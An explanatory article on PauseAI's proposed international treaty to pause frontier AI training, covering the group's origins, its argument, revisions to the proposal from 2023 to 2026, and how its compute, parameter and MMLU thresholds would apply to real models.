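# PauseAI's Proposal for an International Treaty Pausing Frontier AI Training

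## PauseAI and the idea of pausing AI training

PauseAI is an international campaign group that wants governments to halt the training of the most powerful general-purpose AI systems until developers know how to build them safely and the public can keep them under democratic control. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, started it in May 2023, two months after a widely signed open letter called for AI companies to pause for at least six months. The group sets out its demand in a short policy text, the PauseAI Proposal, which it periodically revises. In the version of 9 October 2024, PauseAI (2024) asked for an international treaty, an agency similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (which inspects nuclear sites around the world), and rules on both the training and the release of AI models.

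### What happens in training

A modern AI model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called parameters, that determine how it responds to a given input. A training run is the computation that sets these parameters. For a chatbot, the model processes an enormous amount of text, predicting each next word, and a program adjusts the parameters slightly in whichever direction would have improved the prediction. This happens before any customer uses the model.

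Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as one multiplication, and the size of a run is the total number of operations it uses. One of the limits in the October 2024 proposal is 10^25 FLOP, a 1 followed by 25 zeros. A person doing one operation every second would need about 300 million billion years to reach it. Compute is the general word for the specialised chips that do this arithmetic and the data centres that house them. More compute allows a larger training run or a faster one.

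A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. GPT-4 was a frontier model when the American company OpenAI released it in March 2023, but it is now far behind the frontier. A rule about "the frontier" therefore applies to newer models as the field advances, unlike a rule about GPT-4.

Deployment is the moment a developer puts a finished model to use, for instance in a phone app. Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what people actually want from it. If a call centre pays staff by the number of calls they finish, they may hang up on customers with difficult problems. AI developers run into the same trouble when training rewards a measurable stand-in for good behaviour, and the mistake could be much harder to notice in a system more capable than its overseers.

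### From the open letter to PauseAI

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tries to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* on 22 March 2023, about a week after GPT-4 came out. The letter called on every AI laboratory to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. During the pause, the laboratories were to work with outside experts on shared safety protocols strict enough to make new systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter asked governments to impose a moratorium only if the companies failed to agree on a pause quickly. More than 31,000 people eventually signed.

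Governments did not seem eager to take on that role. On the day The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported on the letter, the British government published its approach to AI and promised to "avoid heavy-handed legislation which could stifle innovation".

Many readers asked what "more powerful than GPT-4" could mean in practice. Future of Life Institute staff answered in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that most researchers accepted a training run's total computation as a good proxy for a model's power, so a pause could apply to runs above some threshold. PauseAI later built on this idea. The staff also conceded that the governance reforms they wanted would take longer than six months.

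No pause followed. Two of the many criticisms of the letter foreshadowed PauseAI's later demands. Bill Gates declined to sign and doubted that asking one group to pause would solve the problem. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned about AI for decades, thought the letter too timid and wanted an indefinite pause because solving alignment might take decades.

Meindertsma was running a software firm at the time. His earlier projects included an online platform for citizens to take part in political decisions, according to the podcast Clearer Thinking, and he had read about AI safety for several years. According to PauseAI's *About Us*, the group was founded in Utrecht in May 2023, when he put his job on hold because he could no longer ignore the danger. He told Meaker (2023), for the WIRED profile *Safety First*, that he cried every other day and that each goodbye to his parents or friends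 felt like it could be the last. The group's first public action was a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels.

PauseAI's demand differs from the 2023 letter in two ways. It addresses governments first, asking them to bind the companies by treaty. It also calls for a pause that lasts until a condition is met, whereas the letter called for a pause of at least six months. PauseAI wrote in October 2024 that if nobody ever solves alignment, the world should never allow the training of such systems.

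These two changes are connected. The Future of Life Institute could reassure people worried about rival countries that six months was too short for anyone to catch up. That argument doesn't work for a pause that may last for decades, and the obvious alternative is for rivals to stop too, which requires government action. The institute has since moved in this direction. Its September 2025 Statement on Superintelligence calls for an open-ended prohibition on AI far beyond human ability, to last until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support.

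### Who speaks for PauseAI, and who does not

Several legally separate bodies use the name PauseAI. The proposal belongs to the international one, PauseAI Global, which runs the website where it appears. PauseAI's organisation page of March 2026 describes a federation of local chapters around this global body. Paid executives under the chief executive, Maxime Fournes, make the decisions, and a board chaired by Meindertsma approves the strategy and the annual budget. Da Rui and Fournes write in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* (2026) that chapters have real autonomy but may not contradict a small set of founding documents, and that the centre can withdraw their licence to use the brand. They put PauseAI's total spending at under $600,000 over three years, across more than 15 countries.

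PauseAI US is the group easiest to confuse with the rest. Holly Elmore, an evolutionary biologist, founded it after the 2023 letter, and PauseAI says it was registered as a nonprofit in California in January 2024. PauseAI's own website has listed Elmore among the leaders of its national chapters. Yet da Rui and Fournes write that PauseAI US is "a distinct entity with a different leadership team and approach", and that their account of the movement does not cover it. The two groups make similar demands, but a statement from PauseAI US commits only PauseAI US. In her profile on the Future of Life Institute's website, *Holly Elmore*, she describes her group's aim as an international treaty that pauses frontier development until there is "representative oversight" and the work can continue safely.

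PauseAI UK, run by Joseph Miller, has its own company but is much closer to the global body. In *One year of PauseAI UK*, Miller names PauseAI Global's proposal as the chapter's main policy goal and leaves drafting treaty texts to others, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded. He counts about 20 volunteers who give more than three hours a month behind the scenes, and perhaps 100 who reliably turn up when asked.

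Activists in Oakland, California, formed Stop AI in 2024 to seek a permanent ban on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at nearly any intellectual task. PauseAI wants a pause that can end, although this difference shrinks if alignment turns out to be unsolvable. The groups differ more in their tactics. Police have arrested some Stop AI members for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices. Da Rui and Fournes treat protests as a way to show politicians how many voters care, and they list violent or illegal action by people associated with PauseAI among the things that could destroy its legitimacy.

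Stop the AI Race addresses companies, as the 2023 letter did. On 21 March 2026 its supporters marched to the San Francisco offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI* (Campbell, 2026) reports dozens of marchers at the start. On its event page, Stop the AI Race asked every chief executive to promise publicly to pause frontier development if every other laboratory does the same. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had already said in January that he would be open to this. Such a promise seems easy to make, since it binds no company until all of them have made it.

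The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving is less sure that a conditional commitment is easier to ask for. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) points out that a company with such a commitment has to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing, which companies tend not to do. The group has since turned to public authorities too. In *Michael Trazzi's Quick takes*, Trazzi announced a later march to ask San Francisco's mayor and board of supervisors to enforce a pause within the city.

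### The argument in five premises

PauseAI does not number the steps of its reasoning, but its case for a treaty depends on five claims.

1. **The risk is grave.** PauseAI's founders feared existential risk, meaning the extinction of humanity or a comparable and permanent disaster. The proposal also rests on a second worry, about power: in PauseAI's view a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, is too powerful for one company or country to control, even if it is safe in the technical sense. Many people reject the premise or give it less weight. The AI ethicist Timnit Gebru and others objected in 2023 that the open letter amplified science fiction at the expense of harms already under way, and WIRED introduced the portrait by Meaker with the verdict that such warnings were "far-fetched, but not that far-fetched".

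2. **Safety methods lag behind capabilities.** The signatories of the 2023 letter wrote that not even the creators of these systems could understand, predict or reliably control them. Better evidence that the worry extends beyond campaigners came in July 2026, when 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter that the blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, printed in full. They saw a "real risk" that capabilities would accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They stopped well short of PauseAI's conclusion, though, and asked the US government only to help develop the tools for slowing down.

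3. **Racing prevents anyone from stopping alone.** The first company to build a more powerful system stands to make a great deal of money, and the first country stands to gain power. For that reason PauseAI's *Theory of Change* contains no expectation that any single company or country will pause. The employees' letter has the same diagnosis, of intense competitive pressure on each company and country. The blogger Scott Alexander agrees on the practical upshot: Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, favours a global pause and argues against telling safety-minded companies to stop while others race on. Irving thinks this dismisses solo pauses too fast. A laboratory could halt its training, move its staff to alignment and product work, and start again if nobody followed. If he is right, the premise holds for long pauses and fails for short, revocable ones. PauseAI's own text is not quite consistent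 here either, since it also urges individual countries, the United States above all, to pause right now.

4. **A treaty can stop the race.** If everyone stops together, nobody loses ground by stopping. PauseAI's precedents are the bans on blinding laser weapons and on CFCs, the refrigerant gases that damaged the ozone layer. They show that states can give up a technology by agreement, but neither technology offered anything like the money and power that PauseAI itself expects from advanced AI. da Rui and Fournes concede as much. States agreed to limits on human cloning without much public pressure, they write, while the incentives to continue with AI are so strong that a treaty needs an organised constituency behind it. It would also need the will of several major powers. They argue that Chinese experts and officials take the risks more seriously than talk of a race suggests, but they also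 mention a reported Chinese plan to spend $295 billion on data centres, and PauseAI has no organised presence in Asia yet.

5. **Chips make the treaty enforceable.** Large training runs need huge numbers of advanced chips, and very few companies can make them. PauseAI calls this supply chain "highly centralized" and argues that inspectors could therefore oversee it worldwide, with help from data-centre inspections and whistleblowers, among other methods. *One year of PauseAI UK* gives the same reason for thinking a global pause enforceable. The premise is strongest while training is expensive. PauseAI expects the cost to keep falling, until someone could train a potentially superintelligent model for a few thousand dollars or less, perhaps on consumer hardware. To prepare for that, the October 2024 proposal includes possible limits on publishing more efficient training algorithms and on making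 chips more powerful.

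## How the proposal's text changed from 2023 to 2026

PauseAI's first demands were short and set no thresholds. In its press release for the protest outside Microsoft's Brussels office on 23 May 2023, PauseAI (2023) called on governments to organise a summit on the risks of AI and to pause AI development "until we are sufficiently prepared". The press release doesn't mention a treaty or an agency, but it already includes the argument that neither companies nor countries will stop alone, which PauseAI has kept in every later version.

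### What PauseAI asked for in 2023

PauseAI's demands became more specific over the summer of 2023. On 8 June, a day after the British government announced that it would host an AI summit, PauseAI (2023) urged the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, to make a pause the summit's priority. In the press release, protesters suggested that Britain and the United States could pause on their own until then. In July, when the UN Security Council was about to discuss AI, PauseAI appealed to the Council and narrowed its demand from a pause on AI development in general to a pause on training the most powerful systems. The group considered the Council one of the very few bodies where states could form a treaty for such a pause.

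The fullest account from 2023 is an op-ed that TIME published in July. Meindertsma wrote it with Otto Barten, who directs the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that informs the public about extinction risks, so it isn't strictly PauseAI policy. They wanted governments to ban training any model likely to exceed GPT-4. Officials would judge this by the amount of computation used in training, adjusting the figure over time as algorithms became more efficient. They argued that the United States and Britain could start at very short notice because the leading laboratories were there. Countries could then sign a treaty at the British summit that autumn to address competition between nations, with help from an international agency. They thought it might be unwise to leave China out. For the longer term, they suggested ensuring that new consumer hardware cannot do large-scale AI training,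 and closely monitoring all hardware that can.

They also set a stricter condition for resuming than "sufficiently prepared". Developers would have to convince regulators that a particular model risked neither a takeover nor an uncontrolled intelligence explosion, a runaway loop in which AI systems improve AI systems. Scientists would first have to solve alignment, and other problems would need answers too, such as how to combine the values of people who disagree.

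By October the wording was harsher. Before a day of protests in eight countries, PauseAI (2023) called for "a ban on the creation of a superintelligent AI". The group argued that rules had to apply before training starts because a new capability is very hard to contain once it exists. Matt Clifford, the British government's representative for the summit, had already said that a pause would be premature.

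PauseAI's page for the October 2023 protests linked to "our entire proposal", so a written proposal existed by then. No dated copy of that text is in circulation, and the statements above are the best guide to it. The earliest dated text is from 2 May 2024 and is cited in Wikipedia's article *PauseAI*. Its headline refers to systems "more powerful than GPT-4", and it has three main measures: an international agency, a safety condition for training, and a rule against deploying models with dangerous capabilities. The core of the October 2024 version is therefore at least five months older than its date.

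### The dated versions side by side

The full versions of 9 October 2024 and 4 February 2025 are available, the latter in a copy of PauseAI's website hosted elsewhere. For 2026, an outside catalogue of AI policy sources quotes five passages from a version it dates to 5 April. PauseAI may have kept the older wording on subjects those passages do not cover.

The dates are only a rough guide to when the text changed. According to PauseAI's instructions for editing its website, editors enter each page's date by hand, but the site republishes a page automatically once someone accepts an edit, so the text can change while the date stays the same. This may have happened to the version dated 4 February 2025, which lists three AI safety summits so far, although the Paris summit, the third in the main series, didn't open until 10 February. Either PauseAI was counting a smaller San Francisco meeting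 from November 2024, or someone edited the text later.

| | 2023 statements | 9 October 2024 | 4 February 2025 | 5 April 2026 (five passages) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headline demand | Pause AI development; then pause the largest training runs; by October, ban superintelligence | Pause training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4" | "Temporary pause" on training "the most powerful general AI systems" | "Global pause" |
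| Threshold | Likely to exceed GPT-4, judged by training compute, with a correction for better algorithms | Any one of: over 10^12 parameters; over 10^25 FLOP; capabilities likely to exceed GPT-4 | Same two numbers; the third test is now an expected score above 86% on the MMLU benchmark | No passage |
| Treaty process | Summit; UN Security Council; treaty at the British summit | Treaty from a summit, with the signatures of all UN members | New, fast process; US and China both involved; no veto for any single country; buy-in from all | No passage |
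| Agency | An international AI agency, with no list of duties | IAEA-like agency that approves deployments and large training runs and holds meetings on safety research | Same | Now has a name, the AI Safety Agency (AISA) |
| Deployment | Only if regulators see no risk of takeover or intelligence explosion | Only once a model has no dangerous capabilities | Same, with the label "pre-deployment evaluation" | Adds a veto for coalitions of countries over safe superhuman AI |
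| Chips and algorithms | Monitor capable hardware; keep consumer hardware incapable of large-scale training | Track chips and inspect sites; consider limits on publishing algorithms and on faster hardware | Same, with a link to a page on enforcement | Same checks and limits; new precedent for limits on publication |
| National action | Britain and the US could pause first | Countries should pause now, especially the US or California | Same | No expectation that countries will pause alone for long |

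### The change that PauseAI explained

The proposed treaty process changed most between October 2024 and February 2025, and this is the only change PauseAI explained in the proposal. In October 2024, PauseAI proposed the ordinary path, in which leaders would agree on a treaty at a summit and every UN member state would sign it. Four months later, PauseAI wrote that the summits had produced nothing legally binding, that treaty-making tends to be slow and prone to vetoes, and that there may not be enough time for it. It called instead for a fast new process that no single country could block.

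Taken literally, the October 2024 wording gave each of the 193 UN members a veto, because it required all of them to sign. The 2023 appeal to the Security Council had a similar weakness, since any of the Council's five permanent members can block a resolution. PauseAI had not always asked for universal membership. Its *Towards the next AI Safety Summit (Seoul 2024)*, a page from before the May 2024 summit, describes the treaty as an agreement between "the participating states". The February 2025 version drops the signature requirement but keeps a phrase about "buy-in from all countries", which is hard to reconcile with the rule that no country may block the treaty.

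PauseAI's *Why we need AI Safety Summits* shows the group's disappointment with the Bletchley Park and Seoul summits. The first, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, had only about 100 invited guests. All 28 countries attending signed a declaration that acknowledged the risks, including problems of control, but was not binding. The Seoul summit, which governments first planned as a "virtual mini summit", ended with a statement from 27 countries and voluntary commitments from 16 companies. PauseAI remarked that companies had ignored earlier commitments of this kind.

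France then postponed its summit from November 2024 to February 2025 and dropped "Safety" from the name. PauseAI had heard that safety would be one of five tracks there, and thought the meeting was increasingly unlikely to lead to the regulation it wanted.

The same page may also explain why the new process has to involve both the United States and China. When the US government invited a new network of national AI safety institutes to San Francisco in November 2024, China was not among the initial members, and PauseAI called this a missed opportunity. PauseAI never linked this criticism to the requirement. Barten and Meindertsma had already raised China's absence as a problem in 2023, but the proposal did not require both countries' involvement until February 2025.

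### Changes without a stated reason

PauseAI did not explain its other edits, so the reasons below are guesses. The most visible edit removed GPT-4's name. The three tests in the table defined "more powerful than GPT-4" in October 2024, and nearly identical tests defined "general AI models" in February 2025. The limits on parameters and FLOP stayed the same, but the capability test changed from a comparison with GPT-4 to a score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for AI models covering 57 subjects. OpenAI had reported a score of 86.4% for GPT-4, so PauseAI kept the threshold at roughly that model's level.

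The most likely reason for the new wording is GPT-4's age. By February 2025 it was almost two years old, and anyone could use better models for free. "More powerful than GPT-4" was starting to sound like a demand to go back, which is not what most people mean by a pause. The new phrase, "the most powerful general AI systems", avoids that problem, but the limits themselves are still fixed. The rule therefore covers every model above a line that the field had already largely passed, not just the handful of leading models that the headline suggests.

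PauseAI also added the word "temporary", perhaps to distinguish itself from groups that want a permanent ban, such as Stop AI, or to reassure people who worry that a pause would never end. But the version with "temporary" in its headline still rules out such training forever if alignment turns out to be unsolvable. PauseAI hopes that research will allow the pause to end, but it set no end date.

The agency hardly changed between 2024 and 2025. In both versions it approves deployments, approves training runs above a certain size (PauseAI's example is 1 billion parameters) and holds periodic meetings about progress in safety research. By April 2026 PauseAI had named it AISA and changed its description from "similar to" the IAEA to "inspired by" it. The weaker comparison could equally reflect duties that the IAEA doesn't have or ordinary copy-editing. It is also unclear whether AISA would carry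 out the inspections itself, because the catalogue's quotation has an ellipsis between the sentence about the agency and the list of inspection methods.

The largest known addition of 2026 would let a big enough coalition of treaty countries block the deployment of a superhuman AI system, even a safe one, and object to details such as its instructions or the values built into it. This power probably grew out of the requirement in the 2024 and 2025 versions for "strong democratic control" over any superintelligence. PauseAI did not explain in those versions how such control would work. The new veto is consistent with the February 2025 rule against single-country vetoes, which is meant to keep one country from stopping the treaty, because it requires many countries to act together and applies only to particular uses of AI.

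All three versions list the same nine methods of checking for forbidden training runs, in the same order, from tracking chips and monitoring energy use to rewarding whistleblowers. PauseAI did change its argument for limiting the publication of efficient training algorithms. In 2024 and 2025 it wrote that governments could ban such publications in much the same way as they ban illegal pornography. By 2026 it pointed to biosecurity instead, where it said limits on publishing dangerous research have been quite effective. Biosecurity is a closer precedent, since it also concerns scientific findings with legitimate uses, and the comparison seems less likely to offend the researchers whose papers PauseAI would restrict.

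In 2023 PauseAI's campaigners, and its founder in TIME, wanted Britain and the United States to act first. The later versions single out the United States, "or California, specifically", as the home of virtually all the leading companies. The October 2024 text mentions Britain only as the host of a summit, and the February 2025 text doesn't mention it. PauseAI may have concluded that a British pause would stop too little AI development, or that the British government was no longer likely to lead.

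Much of the text did not change between October 2024 and February 2025. PauseAI kept its two secondary measures for slowing AI down, which are banning training on copyrighted material and holding developers liable for crimes people commit with their systems. It also kept the section on long-term policy word for word. In all three versions, PauseAI cites polling that puts American support for a pause at 64% to 69%.

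### "Pause", "halt" and "ban"

PauseAI describes its aim in quite different words elsewhere on its website. Its undated theory of change sums up the proposal as a wish to "globally halt frontier AI development" until people know how to do it safely and under democratic control. A few paragraphs later, the aim is to "ban superhuman AI through a treaty". On its *About Us* page, PauseAI calls for a pause until "we can prove it's safe", which is a higher bar than knowing how to build it safely. The site's index summarizes *Building the Pause Button*, the page on enforcement, in one line about how to prevent anyone from creating a superintelligence.

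The wording seems to vary with the audience at least as much as with the year. "Halt" and "ban" both appear in the press release of October 2023, a year before the earliest complete version of the proposal available, and a 2026 edition of PauseAI's index still summarizes the proposal as a "temporary pause", so the dates don't show a campaign hardening from a pause to a halt to a ban. At its Brussels demonstration in February 2026, PauseAI (2026) collected signatures for "a global pause on frontier AI development". A few days later, more than 300 people marched through London to the offices of Google and Meta, and PauseAI (2026) described their demand as a pause on "frontier AI systems" in one line of its press release and on "advanced AI" in another. The marchers wanted chief executives to support a pause publicly, which PauseAI had already asked companies to do in October 2023.

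These phrases share a purpose but describe different policies. Suppose that in 2026 a company trains a chatbot with 3 × 10^25 FLOP to catch up with its rivals. The October 2024 and February 2025 rules would allow this only if somebody could guarantee the model's safety. A ban on superintelligence would certainly allow it, and a halt to frontier development might, since the model would be far behind the frontier.

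A pause on training would not stop a leading company from writing software that lets its existing model, without further training, work unsupervised for days instead of hours. This is frontier AI development in any normal sense.

The phrases are compatible if superintelligence is the thing to prevent and the pause on large training runs is the means. This is probably what the campaigners intend, and PauseAI's summary of the Pause Button page supports it by moving from what a pause would look like to preventing superintelligence. It also explains why they would cover models that are clearly not superintelligent, since nobody can be sure in advance which training run will produce superintelligence. But a government that wanted to adopt "PauseAI's policy" would write a different law depending on which phrase it started from. The ban on superintelligence is also ambiguous because the October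 2023 press release gives no condition for lifting it. The coalition veto of 2026 partly settles this, since countries would have no use for a veto over a "safe superhuman AI system" if PauseAI wanted to forbid such systems forever.

The theory of change also contains a route to a pause that doesn't depend on the proposal. Nvidia designs virtually all the chips that companies use for training, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces them, and TSMC depends on machines from the Dutch company ASML. PauseAI argues that if any one of the three stopped, the whole industry would have to stop. The group acted on this idea in December 2025 by protesting in Amsterdam to urge ASML and the Dutch government to stop supplying companies that develop superintelligence. A supply cut could produce a global halt, but a much less selective one than the proposal describes. Without new chips, the hospital software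 that PauseAI wants to spare would also run short of computing power, and there would be no agency to approve a training run that turned out to be safe.

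## Which AI systems the pause would cover

PauseAI's February 2025 proposal would cover "general" models, meaning any with more than a trillion parameters, more than 10^25 FLOP used in training, or an expected score above 86% on the MMLU exam. In October 2024, the third criterion was a comparison with GPT-4. Developers could train a covered model only if its safety "can be guaranteed", and PauseAI doesn't think anyone can guarantee this yet.

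The available passages from PauseAI's April 2026 version contain no threshold, so it is unclear whether the tests are still in the text. Elsewhere that year the group described its target in words. PauseAI (2026), in a document on how the movement is organised, calls for a pause on "the most powerful AI systems", while da Rui and Fournes ask for one on "advanced general-purpose AI development". *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?*, an undated PauseAI page that answers common objections, still has the comparison with GPT-4 instead of the exam. The latest dated tests are from February 2025.

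### Counting to 10^25

Parameters are easy to count, but compute takes more work. Engineers can estimate it in two ways.

One way to estimate training compute is to multiply the model's number of parameters by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training data, and then by six, because each parameter requires about six operations per token. Two of these are for making a prediction and four are for calculating the corrections. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying 6 by 405 billion and by 15.6 trillion gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations (FLOP), the same figure Meta published.

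The other way to estimate training compute is to multiply the number of chips by the running time and by the useful speed of each chip. Nvidia's H100, which became the standard training chip in 2023, has a peak speed of just under 10^15 FLOP per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Real runs are much slower because chips wait for data from memory and from each other, and some break down. Meta reported 30.84 million H100-hours for Llama 3.1 405B, which implies about 3.4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second per chip, or a third of the peak. A round figure of 3.5 × 10^14 is realistic.

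At that speed, 10^25 FLOP takes about 331,000 chip-days. A company with 10,000 H100s would reach the limit in 33 days. With 100,000 it would take a little over three days, and with 1,000 about eleven months.

The limit applies to the total computation used in training, so a developer can't get around it by training slowly, though a slower run is harder to notice. According to *Is a pause enforceable*, a summary of a paper on verifying AI agreements, inspectors could probably find hidden computing capacity down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents if its owner made no special effort to conceal it. A developer training slowly on 1,000 chips would be well below that.

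PauseAI also doesn't define "used for training". Developers often train a model on general text and then train it further on human feedback or on problems with checkable answers, sometimes using material that another large model wrote. Counting only the first stage could leave out much of the training. The parameter limit is similarly unclear because many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025, has about a trillion parameters in total but uses 32 billion at a time, so it is either right at the limit or far below it, depending on which number officials count.

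### Where real models fall

Seven models illustrate how the tests work. Several of the FLOP figures are estimates made with the two methods above, because developers often don't publish the actual figures.

| Model | Parameters | Training FLOP | MMLU score | Tests it meets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | Unpublished | About 2 × 10^25 | 86.4% | Compute, capability |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 87% to 89% | Compute, capability |
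| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 671 billion | About 3 × 10^24 | 88.5% | Capability only |
| gpt-oss-120b (2025) | 117 billion | About 3 × 10^24 | 86% to 90% | Capability only |
| ESM3, a protein model (2024) | 98 billion | About 10^24 | Can't sit the exam | None |
| GPT-2 (2019) | 1.5 billion | About 10^21 | Far below 86% | None |
| AlphaFold 2, a protein model (2021) | 93 million | Far below 10^25 | Can't sit the exam | None |

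PauseAI's tests were meant to define "more powerful than GPT-4", but GPT-4 itself appears to exceed the limit in the first row. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing power behind AI models, estimates that GPT-4 used about twice the permitted FLOP.

By June 2025, Epoch had counted more than 30 models that used at least 10^25 FLOP, the proposed limit. Epoch estimates that Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released a month later, used around 5 × 10^26 FLOP, fifty times the limit. The leading models of 2026 are very probably over it too.

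### A pause or a rollback

During the 2023 debate, a ban on training models with more compute than GPT-4 would have been a pause in the ordinary sense, since almost no models were above that level. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, Scott Alexander's account of a debate among people worried about AI risk, gives such a ban as an example of what most participants had in mind. Smaller models would be unrestricted, or would go through a regulator similar to the US Food and Drug Administration. Frontier models now use much more compute than GPT-4 did.

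PauseAI's rule restricts "training", so it covers new runs. Neither dated version has a clause on models finished before the treaty. By contrast, staff at the Future of Life Institute wrote that the 2023 open letter did not imply a ban on using systems already on the market. PauseAI's undated *FAQ* says that "almost all currently existing AI would be legal under our proposal". This is surely true by number of models, since most AI systems are tiny. But "almost" suggests that a few existing models would not be legal, and PauseAI doesn't identify them or propose a way to withdraw them.

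So the proposal would most likely let people keep using existing models but bar developers from training some new models that are no more capable. For example, a company that runs its customer service on a model it trained in 2024 with 2 × 10^25 FLOP could presumably keep using that model. But it couldn't train a cheaper replacement that scores 88% on MMLU, even if the replacement could do nothing new.

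Updates to existing models are a harder case because the 10^25 test applies to the model, not to the latest round of training. Read literally, it would forbid even an hour of further training on a model already above the limit, including training it to refuse requests for help with weapons. MIRI's draft treaty has a separate limit for updates. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) proposes to monitor training runs above 10^22 FLOP and prohibit those above 10^24, but to cap further training of an existing model at 10^23. That allows roughly eight hours of training on 10,000 H100s, which is enough for many repairs.

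MIRI's general limit is ten times lower than PauseAI's, so a rollback isn't necessarily a drafting mistake, and there is a decent argument for one. According to *AI breakout time*, a post on the forum LessWrong, existing models already help researchers build their successors, so each step towards dangerous capabilities is faster than the last. The higher a treaty sets its limit, the less time a violator needs to get from the permitted level to a dangerous one. A limit at the 2026 frontier would leave the smallest margin. PauseAI could defend its old threshold on these grounds, but it would need to tell the public that it wants more than a halt at today's level.

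### The MMLU mark

Dan Hendrycks and other researchers published MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) in 2020 as a broad test of what language models know. Its roughly 14,000 questions range from school mathematics to law and virology. Each has four possible answers, so guessing gets 25% on average. Some of the official answers are wrong, so even an ideal model would score less than 100%.

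A fixed percentage is easier to apply than "expected to exceed GPT-4", which doesn't specify the tasks on which a model must do better. However, the 86% MMLU threshold no longer singles out unusually powerful models. DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is well under both of the other numerical limits and would be covered only because of its MMLU score. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, with 72 billion parameters, scored 86.1% in 2024. OpenAI reported a score of 85.3% for gpt-oss-20b, released in August 2025, which has about 21 billion parameters and fits on a good laptop. Later models of that size have probably passed 86%.

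A model's score also depends on how people use it. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has a setting for how long it reasons before answering, and OpenAI reported a score of 85.9% at the lowest setting and 90.0% at the highest. The same model would therefore fall below the limit by about 14 questions or clearly exceed it, depending on the setting. PauseAI would presumably use the highest score, but it doesn't say so.

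PauseAI concedes that a cap on capabilities is "tricky" to enforce because capabilities are hard to predict before training. MMLU scores are easier to predict than this suggests, because developers usually train small versions of a model first and extrapolate. OpenAI reported that it had predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models that used a thousandth of the compute or less. After years of published results, an expert could make a good guess at most new language models' scores from their size and training data.

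Enforcement is still a problem because the developer has the best information and a strong reason to forecast a low score. If a company forecasts 84% and the finished model gets 88%, it is unclear whether the company has broken the treaty. The October 2024 and February 2025 versions both require oversight during training runs, so inspectors could supplement the forecast by giving the exam to the partly trained model at intervals and stopping the run when the score approaches 86%.

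A more serious problem is that MMLU doesn't measure the capabilities PauseAI fears. PauseAI's objections page lists the dangerous ones as manipulating humans, planning strategically and writing code. MMLU has some questions about computer science but none that require a model to carry out a plan. If a company trained a model with 100 billion parameters almost entirely on software, using 5 × 10^24 FLOP, the model might break into computer networks expertly but score 70% on MMLU because it knew little law or history. It would fall below all three limits, so the pause wouldn't cover it. A harmless model that had memorised the published answers would exceed the capability limit.

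### When the same ability takes less compute

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute, through better data and algorithms. Epoch's researchers estimated in 2024, with a wide margin of error, that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language modelling had halved about every eight months over the previous decade, a nearly threefold reduction each year.

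If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, it falls 27-fold in three years. An ability that once took 10^25 FLOP then takes 3.7 × 10^23, which 370 H100s can do in 33 days. If the compute needed falls sixfold a year, a pessimistic assumption, it falls 216-fold in three years, and 46 H100s, which could fit in a few racks, can do the job in the same time. Either way, the developer is far below a fixed limit of 10^25 FLOP and uses too few chips for them to be easy to find if hidden.

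*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024), a study on the Institute for Law & AI's website, makes a good case for using compute thresholds to find the few expensive projects that deserve attention without burdening universities and small firms. It also warns that new algorithms could sharply reduce the compute an advanced model needs, and that compute doesn't track every risk. It recommends using a threshold as a filter that triggers further scrutiny.

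Even a well-enforced compute limit would slow AI progress without stopping it, because algorithms would keep getting more efficient. According to Epoch, the compute used in the largest training runs grew four- to fivefold a year up to 2024. If better algorithms also tripled efficiency each year, effective compute grew about 13-fold a year. A cap would leave only the threefold growth in efficiency. Since AI abilities seem to improve by roughly the same amount with each doubling of effective compute, progress would continue at a little over two-fifths of its old pace. It might be slower still, because researchers discover some efficient algorithms by running large experiments that a pause would prevent.

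PauseAI says its capability test is meant to cover smaller models that could be dangerous, since better data and algorithms can make small models powerful. Training a model that reaches 90% on MMLU would be illegal however little compute it used. Neither dated version of the proposal adopts Barten and Meindertsma's 2023 idea of adjusting the compute limit over time.

The reply works in principle, but governments have much better tools for finding chips than for finding capable software, and PauseAI accepts that hardware is easier to trace. Meindertsma's own work on enforcement concentrates on chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote, proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would prevent dangerous training by restricting access to computing power. Such a system would enforce the 10^25 test well but do little against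 someone who reaches 90% with 46 chips, which is one reason PauseAI also wants limits on publishing efficient algorithms.

In a separate objection on the Effective Altruism Forum, Daniel Tan argued that PauseAI's approach belongs to a period when companies improved AI mainly by training bigger models, whereas they now get more and more of their gains from using extra compute when a model answers a question. Citing a 2024 talk in which OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever described slowdowns in the older method, Tan suggested that training had in a sense already paused by itself.

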